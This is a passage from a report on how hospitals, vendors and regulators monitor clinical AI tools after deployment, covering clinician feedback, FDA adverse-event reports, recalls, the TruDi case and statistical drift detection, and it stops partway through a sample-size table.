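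It was unusually clear who was responsible for the system, because its developers kept maintaining it after launch under the motto "You build it, you own it". They kept a 55-inch screen in their office showing the live application and the model's scores. A one-page fact sheet told clinicians to stop using the model if staff raised concerns about how it was being used.

Sendak and colleagues built the system they describe, and they do not measure whether the changes improved care. The changes they report after launch concern the interface and the workflow around it, so the case provides less evidence about correcting a model's predictions. Duke was both the developer and the hospital. It licensed the model to a company in July 2019, and a hospital that buys it from that company will not have the developers on site.

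### Errors that no one reports

Feedback gives a distorted picture of a system's errors because some errors are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a tool reads scans from 1,000 patients. It correctly flags 60 patients with the disease, wrongly flags 40 without it, and misses 20 who have it. If the hospital reviews only the flagged scans, it can calculate the tool's positive predictive value (60%) but does not find the 20 missed cases. It therefore cannot calculate the tool's sensitivity, which is 75% because the tool found 60 of the 80 patients with the disease.

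To estimate the number of missed cases, the hospital can review a random sample of the scans without a flag. If it picks 90 of the 900, it will find two missed cases on average. Since it reviewed a tenth of the scans, it multiplies by ten to get the correct total of 20. But a single sample is unreliable. About one in eight samples would contain no missed cases, and the tool would seem perfect. A sample with four would suggest 40 missed cases and a sensitivity of 60%. The hospital therefore needs to combine many such samples before it draws conclusions.

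Complaints can even lead the developer to make the wrong change. Imagine that radiologists report 20 of the 40 false alarms but only 2 of the 20 missed cases. The developer receives ten complaints about false alarms for each complaint about a missed case, although the tool made only two false alarms for each case it missed. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the complaints, but the tool would probably miss more cases.

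### When corrections become training data

Developers want to retrain their models on clinicians' corrections, but these contain the clinicians' own mistakes. The model also influences those mistakes, since people tend to accept its wrong advice and overlook what it did not flag.

In the same example, suppose the radiologists see the tool's output before they write their reports. They accept 10 of the 40 false alarms and find only 8 of the 20 cases the tool missed. According to their reports, 70 of the 100 flags were correct, and the tool found 70 of 78 patients with the disease.

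| | True value | Value according to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 60% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 90% |

The comparison makes the tool look much more accurate than it is. If the developer retrains it on these reports, the training data will label the 10 accepted false alarms as disease and the 12 cases everyone overlooked as healthy. Later checks against similar reports would then count both kinds of error as correct.

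A developer can reduce this problem by using labels that do not depend on the radiologist's first impression, such as biopsy results or the patient's diagnosis a year later. These take longer to arrive and exist only for some patients. A hospital can also have a second radiologist read a sample of scans without the AI's output. Corrections are useful even without retraining, because a cluster of them can show an engineer where to look for errors.

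### Why reports stop

Griot and colleagues think that the Brussels physicians stayed silent mainly because they were busy and ratings were optional. They had no reason to click when an answer was good enough, and explaining a problem took more clicks. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* called feedback a "must-have", but wanted to give it within their normal reading work. They were especially annoyed by recurring false alarms, such as when the AI mistakes a nipple shadow or an electrode for disease. Clinicians who repeatedly report the same error and hear nothing will probably stop reporting it, though these studies did not measure the effect of a reply.

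At Mayo, it was often unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for an alert once it was in use. At Brigham and Women's, a member of the software team said one committee would send a proposal to another, which might not meet for a month. The person who had requested the alert was often absent from the discussion. Staff also lacked time to review old alerts, and the hospital had no group whose only job was to improve decision support.

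A hospital that uses a commercial product may understand a problem and still be unable to fix it. The tool in San Diego used one fixed set of instructions for every department and could process only a limited amount of text. Physicians commented on such technical limits 27 times, but the hospital could not remove them because Epic controlled the software. A contract can also restrict what a hospital may tell other customers about a product, and then each hospital has to discover the same fault on its own. It is not known how often this happens with decision support.

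Fear of liability could also discourage reports. Kahl and colleagues point out that physicians are responsible for checking a summary and would be liable for acting on an error in it. A negative rating creates a dated record that a clinician knew of a problem, which a cautious clinician might prefer to avoid. This is plausible, but these studies contain no evidence of how many clinicians withhold reports for that reason.

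There is better evidence that fear of blame affects how hospitals and vendors respond. Staff at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that safety leaders preferred too many alerts to too few because they worried about a missed event or a citation from the hospital accreditor. Khan and Schnipper write that companies selling alert content want a complete set so that nobody can fault them for leaving something out. Hospitals and vendors that remove a useless alert at a clinician's request therefore risk blame for a change that mostly benefits others.

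### What developers need from a report

Developers also complain, reasonably, that many reports contain none of the information they need to investigate an error: what data the system received, which version was running, what it produced and what the clinician thinks it should have produced. In the Brussels pilot, 21 of the 47 ratings had no reason attached, and some comments were as brief as "Not what I asked". In a more useful comment, a user asked why the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology, and the team traced the missing pathology results to an indexing fault.

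Clinicians can also be wrong about an error or have conflicting needs. In Brussels, the assistant mentioned palliative care, which was not in the notes. A physician reported this as a hallucination but added that the team was considering palliative care. In San Diego, emergency physicians and primary care physicians needed different information from a summary. A developer who shortened the summaries for one group could leave out information the other needed.

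Privacy makes it harder to reproduce an error. The details that would explain it are often in the patient's record, which the hospital cannot simply send to a company. Even the Brussels team, which worked inside the hospital, classified the pilot's conversations using only their titles and first messages, to protect patients' anonymity. Benjamin and colleagues list consent, removing identifying details, ownership of the data and relations between companies as obstacles to their central server, though they consider these problems well understood. Software could help by saving the inputs, output and version number inside the hospital whenever someone reports a problem. An engineer could then examine the case there without removing the data.

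### Keeping a log

A hospital or developer also needs a record of what it did with each report. In *FeedbackLogs*, Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023) propose a template for such a record. The template begins with a description of the model, its data and its performance. Each entry records whom the developers asked and why, what information they showed that person, and what the person said. It also lists the possible changes, where and when the developers made one, why they chose it, and how it affected the system's performance. A final summary describes the system after all the changes.

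For the digoxin alert, the entry would contain the complaint about a normal potassium level, the discovery that the rule mishandled text, the decision to accept only numbers, and the drop in alerts that followed. An entry is just as useful when the developer decides against a change, because the developer can give the clinician a reason and the next person with the same complaint does not have to start again. Developers can also use the log later to discover that a repair for one group of users caused a problem for another.

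Barker and colleagues interviewed practitioners and collected three examples from different industries. They did not test whether teams with a log correct more errors. A log also can't make up for missing reports, so a hospital could have a thorough record of false alarms but know almost nothing about missed cases.

### Evidence that feedback leads to better software

Few studies follow feedback through to a measured improvement. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed. Moscow's health department has tested AI products in its radiology network since 2020. A product must first reach an AUROC of at least 0.81 on 100 mammograms, half of them with signs of disease. It then analyses current scans. Each month, testers count its technical failures and an expert reviews a random sample of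 mammograms, initially 20 and later 80.

The study follows a product called Celsus, whose developer received feedback from the testers and from radiologists and updated the model repeatedly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 85% |
| Specificity | 84% | 93% |
| Scans with a technical defect | 9% | 1% |
| Expert's score for live cases (out of 100) | 63 | 72 |

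These are large improvements, but feedback may not have caused all of them. The study did not compare Celsus with a developer who received no feedback, and Celsus might have improved its young product anyway. Two of the researchers work for the company. A developer who repeatedly takes a test with only 100 mammograms may also adapt the model to the test, and the expert's score for live cases did rise less steeply than the accuracy figures. The fall in technical defects is more convincing. The testers counted a defect when the software produced no result or analysed only some of a patient's four images. This definition leaves little room for interpretation, and the count covered almost 600,000 examinations.

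Moscow's arrangement avoids several of the problems described above because it does not depend on a busy radiologist choosing to click, its random samples include unflagged scans, and the developer has to respond to remain in good standing with the programme. But it requires a city-wide imaging network and a public body with enough staff to run the tests.

### The radiology consensus

The European Society of Radiology has recommended that hospitals take a similar approach. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues drafted 13 statements for *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025), and 14 experts voted on them in two rounds. Twelve statements received the required support of at least 75% of the experts.

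The experts want each hospital or department to collect performance data systematically, for example with a partly automated system and staff assigned to it. Some vendors currently rely on voluntary reports from individual doctors. The experts also want every hospital that uses a product to be able to request combined performance data from all of the product's users. Vendors should show the product's original accuracy, with its margin of error, next to the current results, and present a review to hospitals every 6 to 12 months. Clinicians should be able to enter feedback on the same platform and see what colleagues at their hospital have reported.

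Shared data would help a hospital tell a local fault from a general one. If a tool's positive predictive value drops at one hospital and stays the same at 30 others, staff should first look for a new scanner or a broken data feed. If it drops at all of them after an update, the vendor has to act. Common data standards, which the experts also recommend, would spare a hospital with 20 AI products from checking 20 separate platforms.

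The recommendations are expert opinion from a panel drawn from the society's own committees, so developers may object to the cost or to showing customers how badly a product performs elsewhere. Pooling would not correct a bias that all the hospitals share. If every hospital compares the AI with reports by radiologists who have already seen its output, combining a million scans would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. The statements recognise that some uses require extra data for a fair test, such as images reconstructed without AI. For tools that detect disease, hospitals would need confirmed diagnoses and some readings made without the AI.

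## Adverse-event reports and what regulators learn from them

A hospital's complaint about software normally stays between the hospital and the vendor. But if the software counts as a medical device and may have contributed to a death or serious injury, US law requires the hospital or the manufacturer to report it, and the reports go into MAUDE, FDA's public database. FDA receives several hundred thousand reports a year about devices of all kinds, according to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. In principle, the reports let FDA discover faults that no single hospital could recognise from its own cases.

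### From the bedside to FDA

Hospitals and manufacturers have different duties, which FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out:

| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Tells FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tells the manufacturer within 10 working days | No duty to report |
| Manufacturer | Tells FDA within 30 days | Tells FDA within 30 days | Tells FDA within 30 days if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |

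Clinicians and patients can also report to FDA voluntarily. A manufacturer has 30 days to report after receiving information from any source that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*. The manufacturer must also investigate the cause and try to obtain any details missing from the hospital's report.

Manufacturers have to keep a file of complaints and check whether each one describes a reportable event. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in, among other things, a device's safety, reliability or performance. If the product is a regulated device, a critical comment that a doctor types next to a thumbs-down button would probably count as a complaint.

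Suppose a regulated sepsis model gives a septic patient a low score and the patient dies. If a doctor suspects that the score delayed treatment and tells the hospital's safety office, the hospital has to report the death to FDA and the manufacturer. If a nurse notices the infection in time and the patient recovers, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. The death would also go unreported if nobody suspected the software, which is quite likely, because it would look like any other death from sepsis.

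Manufacturers submitted more than 1.2 million device reports after the legal deadline, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. They submitted more than 400,000 of these more than six months after learning of the event.

### Why a loss of accuracy is seldom a reportable event

The reporting system deals with one event at a time, but many errors of predictive models are visible only across a group of patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for a patient who turns out not to have it. This case alone doesn't show that the device is faulty, because the prediction included a 20% chance that the patient didn't have the disease. If the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance and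 only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but no individual report would reveal this.

The same applies to a gradual decline. In the earlier example of 1,000 admissions, 40 patients had sepsis and the model caught 24 of them. If its sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, it catches 20 and misses 20, four more than before. Nobody can tell which four of the 20 missed patients the model would have caught earlier.

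Poor results in one group of patients can be even harder to report. Suppose 10 of the 40 septic patients belong to a minority group, and the model detects sepsis in 3 of them and in 21 of the other 30. Its sensitivity is 30% for the minority and 70% for everyone else, but 60% overall. The device would therefore meet a specification that listed only an overall sensitivity of 60%.

Babic and colleagues' claim that manufacturers currently have no means of reporting such changes seems slightly too strong. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and those specifications include every claim on the label. A fall in sensitivity below the labelled figure could therefore count as a malfunction. The regulation also mentions trend analysis as one way a manufacturer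 may learn of a problem that requires urgent action.

In practice, though, someone has to measure a decline in performance before it can be reported. The manufacturer seldom has the patients' outcomes, and a hospital that measures the decline has no duty to report a malfunction. Software that is merely useless doesn't lead to reports either. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may simply ignore a triage tool they find unhelpful.

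### What the reports on AI devices describe

Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia published the first systematic analysis of these reports in 2023. They could not search FDA's records for devices that use machine learning, so they compiled a list of 508 candidates from earlier publications, looked for reports about them, and checked whether each reported device used machine learning. They found 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021, covering 25 devices. Two of the researchers independently classified the cause and consequences of each event. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the reports, while hospitals and other facilities submitted only 11.

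Problems with the data entering the device caused 82% of the events. Most of these were mechanical or electrical faults rather than the broken data feeds that disable alerts. Parts of scanners moved unexpectedly or broke off, and scans stopped halfway. A single mammography system accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, or 69%. If all 184 concerned data input, such problems caused only 34 of the other 82 events, or 41%. Errors in the algorithm's processing were the main cause of 25 events.

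Problems with how people used a device accounted for 18 events (7%), but 10 of these harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 events caused by the device itself. Use problems were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). In five cases, people who were having a heart attack got a reading of normal heart rhythm from a home monitor, which was not designed to detect heart attacks. At least one of them delayed seeking help.

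The reporting rules may explain part of this fourfold difference. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but it generally has to report a user's mistake only if the mistake may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Harmless mistakes are therefore mostly absent from the database, which makes user mistakes look more dangerous than they are. The difference is a good reason to study how people use these devices, but it does not measure the risk of a mistake.

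The report closest to decision support concerned software that recommends insulin doses. An anonymous person wrote that the software lowered patients' blood sugar too quickly and that several had been harmed, including one who died. The report gave no details of individual cases and the manufacturer could not confirm them, so FDA lacked the information needed to check the allegation.

Babic and colleagues linked 943 adverse-event reports to 823 devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. They write that more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. However, their table shows less concentration. The four largest product categories together account for 776 reports, or 82%, so four devices could hardly have produced more than that.

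A few products dominate the data. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 reports, and a consumer blood-sugar monitor accounts for 275. Babic and colleagues stress that these counts do not make them bad products, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. But the overall totals provide very little information about software that advises clinicians.

The count also depends heavily on the search method. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found only 489 reports when they used FDA's device identification numbers to match reports to 691 AI devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes similar difficulties with several countries' databases. The standard device names have no codes for AI, so the researchers had to screen reports by hand.

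### Whether a report shows what the AI did

Even a report about the right device often lacks the details needed to judge whether the AI was at fault. Babic and colleagues found that all 943 reports in their data lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional. Missing locations are only partly an AI problem, since 90% of reports about medical devices in general lacked them too. But location matters more for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital may fail in another.

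The report categories can mislead too. Two of the 943 reports were classified as deaths, but in both cases the person reporting the death indicated that the device was not responsible. In another report, classified as an injury, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to an analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category, but the regulation explicitly includes injuries that result from user error. The report may well have been correct under the rules, but anyone who used the categories to count AI failures would wrongly include it.

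Summary reports, which combine several events, have similar gaps. In the study that HealthDay covered in October 2026, manufacturers chose "insufficient information" as the device problem in 38% of these reports. They also entered the number of events incorrectly in 423 reports, which left 11,902 events out of the count.

A vague report can still be a useful warning. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined the FDA's reports with safety notices that manufacturers publish in Europe, where the law requires them. Among 903 AI devices, 18 had a report or notice with the code for insufficient information. Half of those 18 had been recalled, compared with 3.8% of the other devices. The numbers are small, and a recall may itself prompt more reports, but a regulator that set vague reports aside could miss real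 problems.

Ren and colleagues found neither an adverse-event report nor a safety notice for 826 of the 903 AI devices. Some of these devices may be very safe, some may be hardly used, and some may have made errors that nobody traced to them.

### Recalls and earlier clinical testing

In a recall, a manufacturer removes a device from use or corrects it, which for software can mean an update. Recalls are better evidence of a fault than individual reports, because the manufacturer has acknowledged a problem that needs correcting. Two recent studies examined whether devices without clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

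*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies.

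Manufacturers issued 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance. This figure can exaggerate how early devices fail, because devices on sale for only a year cannot yet have had a later recall. After allowing for this, Lee and colleagues calculated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so roughly 40% of the devices recalled within five years had their first recall in the first year. Testing before sale and close monitoring soon afterwards could therefore both be useful.

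Ren and colleagues found fewer recalled devices, 43 of 903, but a similar pattern:

| Type of device | Number | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The difference between devices with and without a clinical study became much less certain once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, their model estimated a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Missing information on studies was associated with a 39% higher estimated rate of recall, but the interval ran from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high. Ren and colleagues still counted this as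 an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real.

Hardware was a much stronger predictor of recall. Devices that combined software and hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone (interval 1.9 to 10.7). Decision support is usually software only, so the overall recall rate for AI devices is probably higher than the rate for decision support.

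The two studies cover many of the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other. Ren and colleagues also took their list of devices and recalls from an earlier paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which reports that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study. Companies that run clinical studies may also design and maintain their products more carefully, which could explain the lower recall rate even if the studies themselves prevented no recalls.

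A low recall rate does not prove accuracy either, because a manufacturer that never looks for errors will find few reasons to recall anything. Lee and colleagues also could not count software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, so a developer could correct a badly calibrated model in a routine update without leaving a trace in these data.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Although it is not typical decision support, its history shows how difficult it is to infer a cause from the number of adverse-event reports. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years.

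A Reuters investigation published in February 2026 found that FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the company added AI to TruDi, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of the instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to an artery. Both stroke patients have sued, and one lawsuit alleges that TruDi was arguably safer before the change. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

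Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI.

The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year, or roughly ninefold. To interpret this increase, let U be the number of operations with the device in a year, p the average number of reportable problems per operation, and q the share of problems that someone reports. Then

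reports per year = U × p × q.

If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021, and hospitals and the company became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold with no increase in the risk per operation. If use and the likelihood of reporting stayed the same, the same increase would mean that the risk had risen ninefold. The public reports include neither figure, so they are compatible with both explanations. FDA warns that its report data are not meant for evaluating changes in the rate of events.

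Even a real increase in risk would not prove that the AI was responsible. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The reported errors mostly concerned the instruments' position, which may depend on other parts of the system. Investigators would need the number of operations with each software version, the system's logs, and a comparison with similar operations without TruDi.

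Integra is therefore right that the reports do not establish a cause. But they don't show that the device is safe either, and a ninefold rise with several severe injuries is a good reason to collect the missing data. The manufacturer is best placed to do this because it knows how many systems it has sold and when it changed the software.

The same gap exists for medical AI as a whole. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, found no single estimate in the literature of AI-related injuries relative to the amount of use. In decision support, errors are usually even harder to link to injuries than in surgery, because a missing alert often goes unnoticed.

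### ECRI's reporting network and survey

Hospitals can also report problems to ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology and has run a free, confidential reporting network since 1972. In August 2026 it expanded the network to cover errors and near misses involving any AI tool in patient care (ECRI, 2026). Its staff investigate each report and tell the person who submitted it what they found. If they identify a risk, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

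This fills several gaps in FDA's system. A hospital can report a wrong recommendation that a nurse caught in time, or an error in software that does not count as a medical device. The reply may also encourage clinicians to report again. But reporting is voluntary and depends on someone noticing the error, so missed cases and slow declines will probably be as rare in the network's data as in MAUDE. The network also doesn't record how often hospitals use each tool. ECRI has since announced that it will work with FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI*, 2026).

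ECRI announced the expansion together with a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. When asked whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The 9% represents about 11 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. ECRI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the respondents or how many people declined to answer. People who had seen an AI error may have been more willing to take part. But safety leaders seldom use these tools themselves and would not know about errors that clinicians never reported.

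The survey also covers AI tools other than decision support. Respondents most often encountered programs that write notes from recorded conversations (37%), followed by decision support in the health record (31%) and language-model assistants (31%). These percentages show how many respondents encountered each kind of tool, not how often the tools are wrong. The 35% who were unsure may be the most informative result, because the respondents' job is to know about safety problems in their organisations.

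### Whether AI-specific reports would help

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if a device's training data or conditions of use have changed significantly. The updates would also cover the device's accuracy in different groups of patients and whether it gives similar results for similar patients. They also recommend stricter quality control of the existing reports and would like independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before manufacturers file reports.

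The number of new reports would be manageable. FDA has authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, according to Reuters, so quarterly updates for all of them would add at most about 5,400 documents a year to the several hundred thousand reports it already receives. But FDA staff would have to understand them, and five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency had lost key staff and was struggling to keep up with new AI devices. Small manufacturers would also have to get data from their customers every quarter, and FDA would have to define what counts as a significant change.

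Adding fields to the form for individual events would help less if people left them blank, as they often do now. A few fields seem worth adding because the manufacturer can fill them in without asking the hospital: whether the device uses machine learning, which version of the software was running, and how often customers used that version. The first would spare researchers from searching by hand for reports about machine-learning devices, and the last would provide the missing denominator for calculating event rates. Fields for the model's inputs and output, and for whether the clinician followed its advice, would help to establish a cause but require work from the hospital, so it would be reasonable to require them only for deaths and serious injuries.

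FDA says that its new reporting system will publish reports in real time instead of quarterly, so researchers will see clusters of similar events sooner. But faster publication alone will not supply details missing from the reports.

An independent investigation of every serious event would improve the evidence most, but it would also be the most expensive proposal. It could delay the first warning if manufacturers had to wait for the result, though the current rules already allow them to file the initial report on time and add the findings later. No improvement to the event form would be enough to reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, because a clinician has no event to describe. The quarterly updates could reveal it, but only if the manufacturer has recent outcomes from the hospitals that use its product.

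## Statistical monitoring of a system in use

When a system loses accuracy gradually, clinicians have no single event to report, so someone has to measure its accuracy repeatedly to detect the loss. The main difficulty is that a hospital may need months to learn that a working program misses more patients than it used to, whereas it can see within hours that a program has stopped running.

### Five layers of monitoring

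*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses. The framework covers whether a system is running properly, how well it performs and what effect it has, and it requires specific actions when a system fails. Dividing monitoring into five layers instead of these three makes it easier to see how soon a hospital can detect each kind of error.

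| Layer | What the hospital measures | How soon it knows | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Runs, failed runs, missing values | Minutes to days | Broken connections, renamed tests | Values that are wrong but plausible |
| Inputs | Patients' ages, test results, image features | Days to weeks | New kinds of patients, new scanners | Concept drift |
| Outputs | Scores, number of alerts, overrides | Days to weeks | Sudden jumps, effects of an update | Faults present from the start |
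| Accuracy | Sensitivity, PPV, calibration | Weeks to years | A decline from any cause | Errors in the label |
| Clinical effect | Time to treatment, complications, deaths | Months to years | Accurate alerts that help nobody | Small effects, and the cause of a change |

In the earlier example of the renamed lactate test, counting missing values would reveal the fault the same day, while checking accuracy might take months. But the algorithm that predicted cost instead of medical need would pass every check in the first three layers, as well as an accuracy check against its own label.

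Clinical effects matter most to patients but are the hardest to monitor. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, warns that evaluating a model's effect on deaths or readmissions takes a lot of time, data and expertise, and that most health systems lack the staff and money to do it fully. A hospital can measure much sooner how quickly patients get antibiotics after an alert, but faster treatment does not prove that patients benefit.

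### Counting runs and failures

The simplest measure is how often a program runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, where radiology uses 17 algorithms built in-house that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images, so they are not typical decision support, but they depend on the same kinds of data feeds. Software emails the technical staff when a run fails, and the team reviews run counts, failures and scanner settings every week.

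The weekly count fell to zero for two algorithms. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, had stopped receiving images because the description attached to each series of scans had changed. Staff ran it on request until they corrected the routing rules. A change in the hospital's technical systems had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Mayo retired that algorithm because another model could do the same job. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, the team often learned of such faults from radiologists waiting for results.

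A third fault took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024, but its running average failure rate stayed below 5%. Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each seemed to be a separate problem. When the team compared all the failed scans in its annual review, it found that a new type of CT scanner often produced images too large for the program. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries from scratch, compared with 19 minutes to correct the algorithm's outline. Mayo stopped sending the large images to the algorithm and developed a new model for them.

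All three faults left the algorithm without a result, which is much easier to detect than a plausible but wrong result. Mayo's team had also built the algorithms and could trace an image from the scanner to the report, which a hospital using a vendor's product often cannot do.

### Testing whether the data have changed

A decision support system may keep running normally after the data it receives have changed. A two-sample test compares data from two periods and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients had no lactate result before the hospital installed its sepsis model, and 240 of 1,000 have none now. If the true share had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear only about 3% of the time. A hospital that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would investigate.

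Dolin and colleagues build a two-stage framework from such tests. The first stage tests whether the data have changed, using the distributions p₀ from before installation and p₁ from the present:

H₀: p₁ = p₀, against H₁: p₁ ≠ p₀.

If the data have changed, the second stage tests whether the model has become worse by more than a tolerated amount:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ.

M₀ is the model's performance before installation, measured for example by its sensitivity. M₁ is the same measure now, and τ is the largest acceptable fall from M₀ to M₁. Clinicians have to help choose τ, because it depends on how much harm each extra missed case causes. A hospital can also compare M₁ with a fixed minimum, such as the sensitivity the vendor promised.

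The tolerance matters because large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. With 10,000 patients in each period, a rise in missing lactate results from 20% to 21.2% would also set off an alarm at the 5% level, although it would probably affect very few scores.

A hospital should check a model's accuracy even when the inputs have not changed, because a test of the inputs cannot detect concept drift, which leaves them unchanged. Dolin and colleagues address this with a first-stage test that includes outcomes. But a hospital that already has the outcomes can test the model's performance directly, so the first stage saves work mainly when outcomes are missing.

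### How much data a shift detector needs

Changes in images are harder to detect than changes in ages or test results, which can be compared one at a time, because an image contains thousands of values. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied this problem with 130,486 photographs of the retina and a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In their most successful method, a second program learns to tell earlier images from recent ones and then sorts images left out of its training. If the two sets were alike, the program could do no better than chance, so a clearly better result means that the images have changed in some way.

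The table shows how often this method detected three simulated shifts after learning from 1,000 images:

| What changed | 50 images tested | 100 images tested | 500 images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of other diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Image quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Patients' sex | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rates for a change in the mix of men and women are about what false alarms alone would produce. The program needed 30,000 training images to detect that change 79% of the time. A small clinic could therefore notice a decline in image quality within weeks but never notice that its mix of men and women had changed.

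### Why a change in the inputs need not matter

The same experiment shows that how easily a shift can be detected is not a reliable sign of how much it matters. The retinopathy model's sensitivity was 66% for both women and men, so missing a shift in the proportion of women would have done little harm by that measure. Sensitivity was 58% for patients without other diseases and 82% for patients with them. Sensitivity could therefore have improved with the shift that was easiest to detect.

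Sensitivity was 67% on excellent images and 66% on adequate ones, but the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to about 3%. Sensitivity varied most by ethnicity, from 50% to 79%. The lowest figure is for Native American patients, who made up only 1% of the data, so it is imprecise.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict death within two weeks and built a detector that compares the model's predictions between periods, so it doesn't need to know which patients died. The detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a more sensitive one, although an engineer reading the list of changes might well have expected a problem.

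At another hospital, the number of tests changed for BNP and D-dimer, which doctors use to look for heart failure and blood clots. The detector found both changes, and the model became less accurate for some patients. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases, and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. The published margins of error reflect differences between five training runs, not the number of patients, so the losses in small groups are less certain than these margins make them look.

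The length of the comparison period also affects whether the detector finds a shift. It found none when Subasri and colleagues treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a single period, but found one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window. A short window reveals brief disruptions but contains fewer patients, so it can miss small changes.

An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to check accuracy, and by itself a weak reason to retrain the model.

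### Waiting for outcomes

Accuracy can only be measured once the outcomes are known, and sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the condition. Let p₀ be the expected sensitivity and p₁ the lower value that the hospital wants to detect. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of confirmed cases is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

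At a hospital with five confirmed cases a week, this gives:

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 6 weeks |
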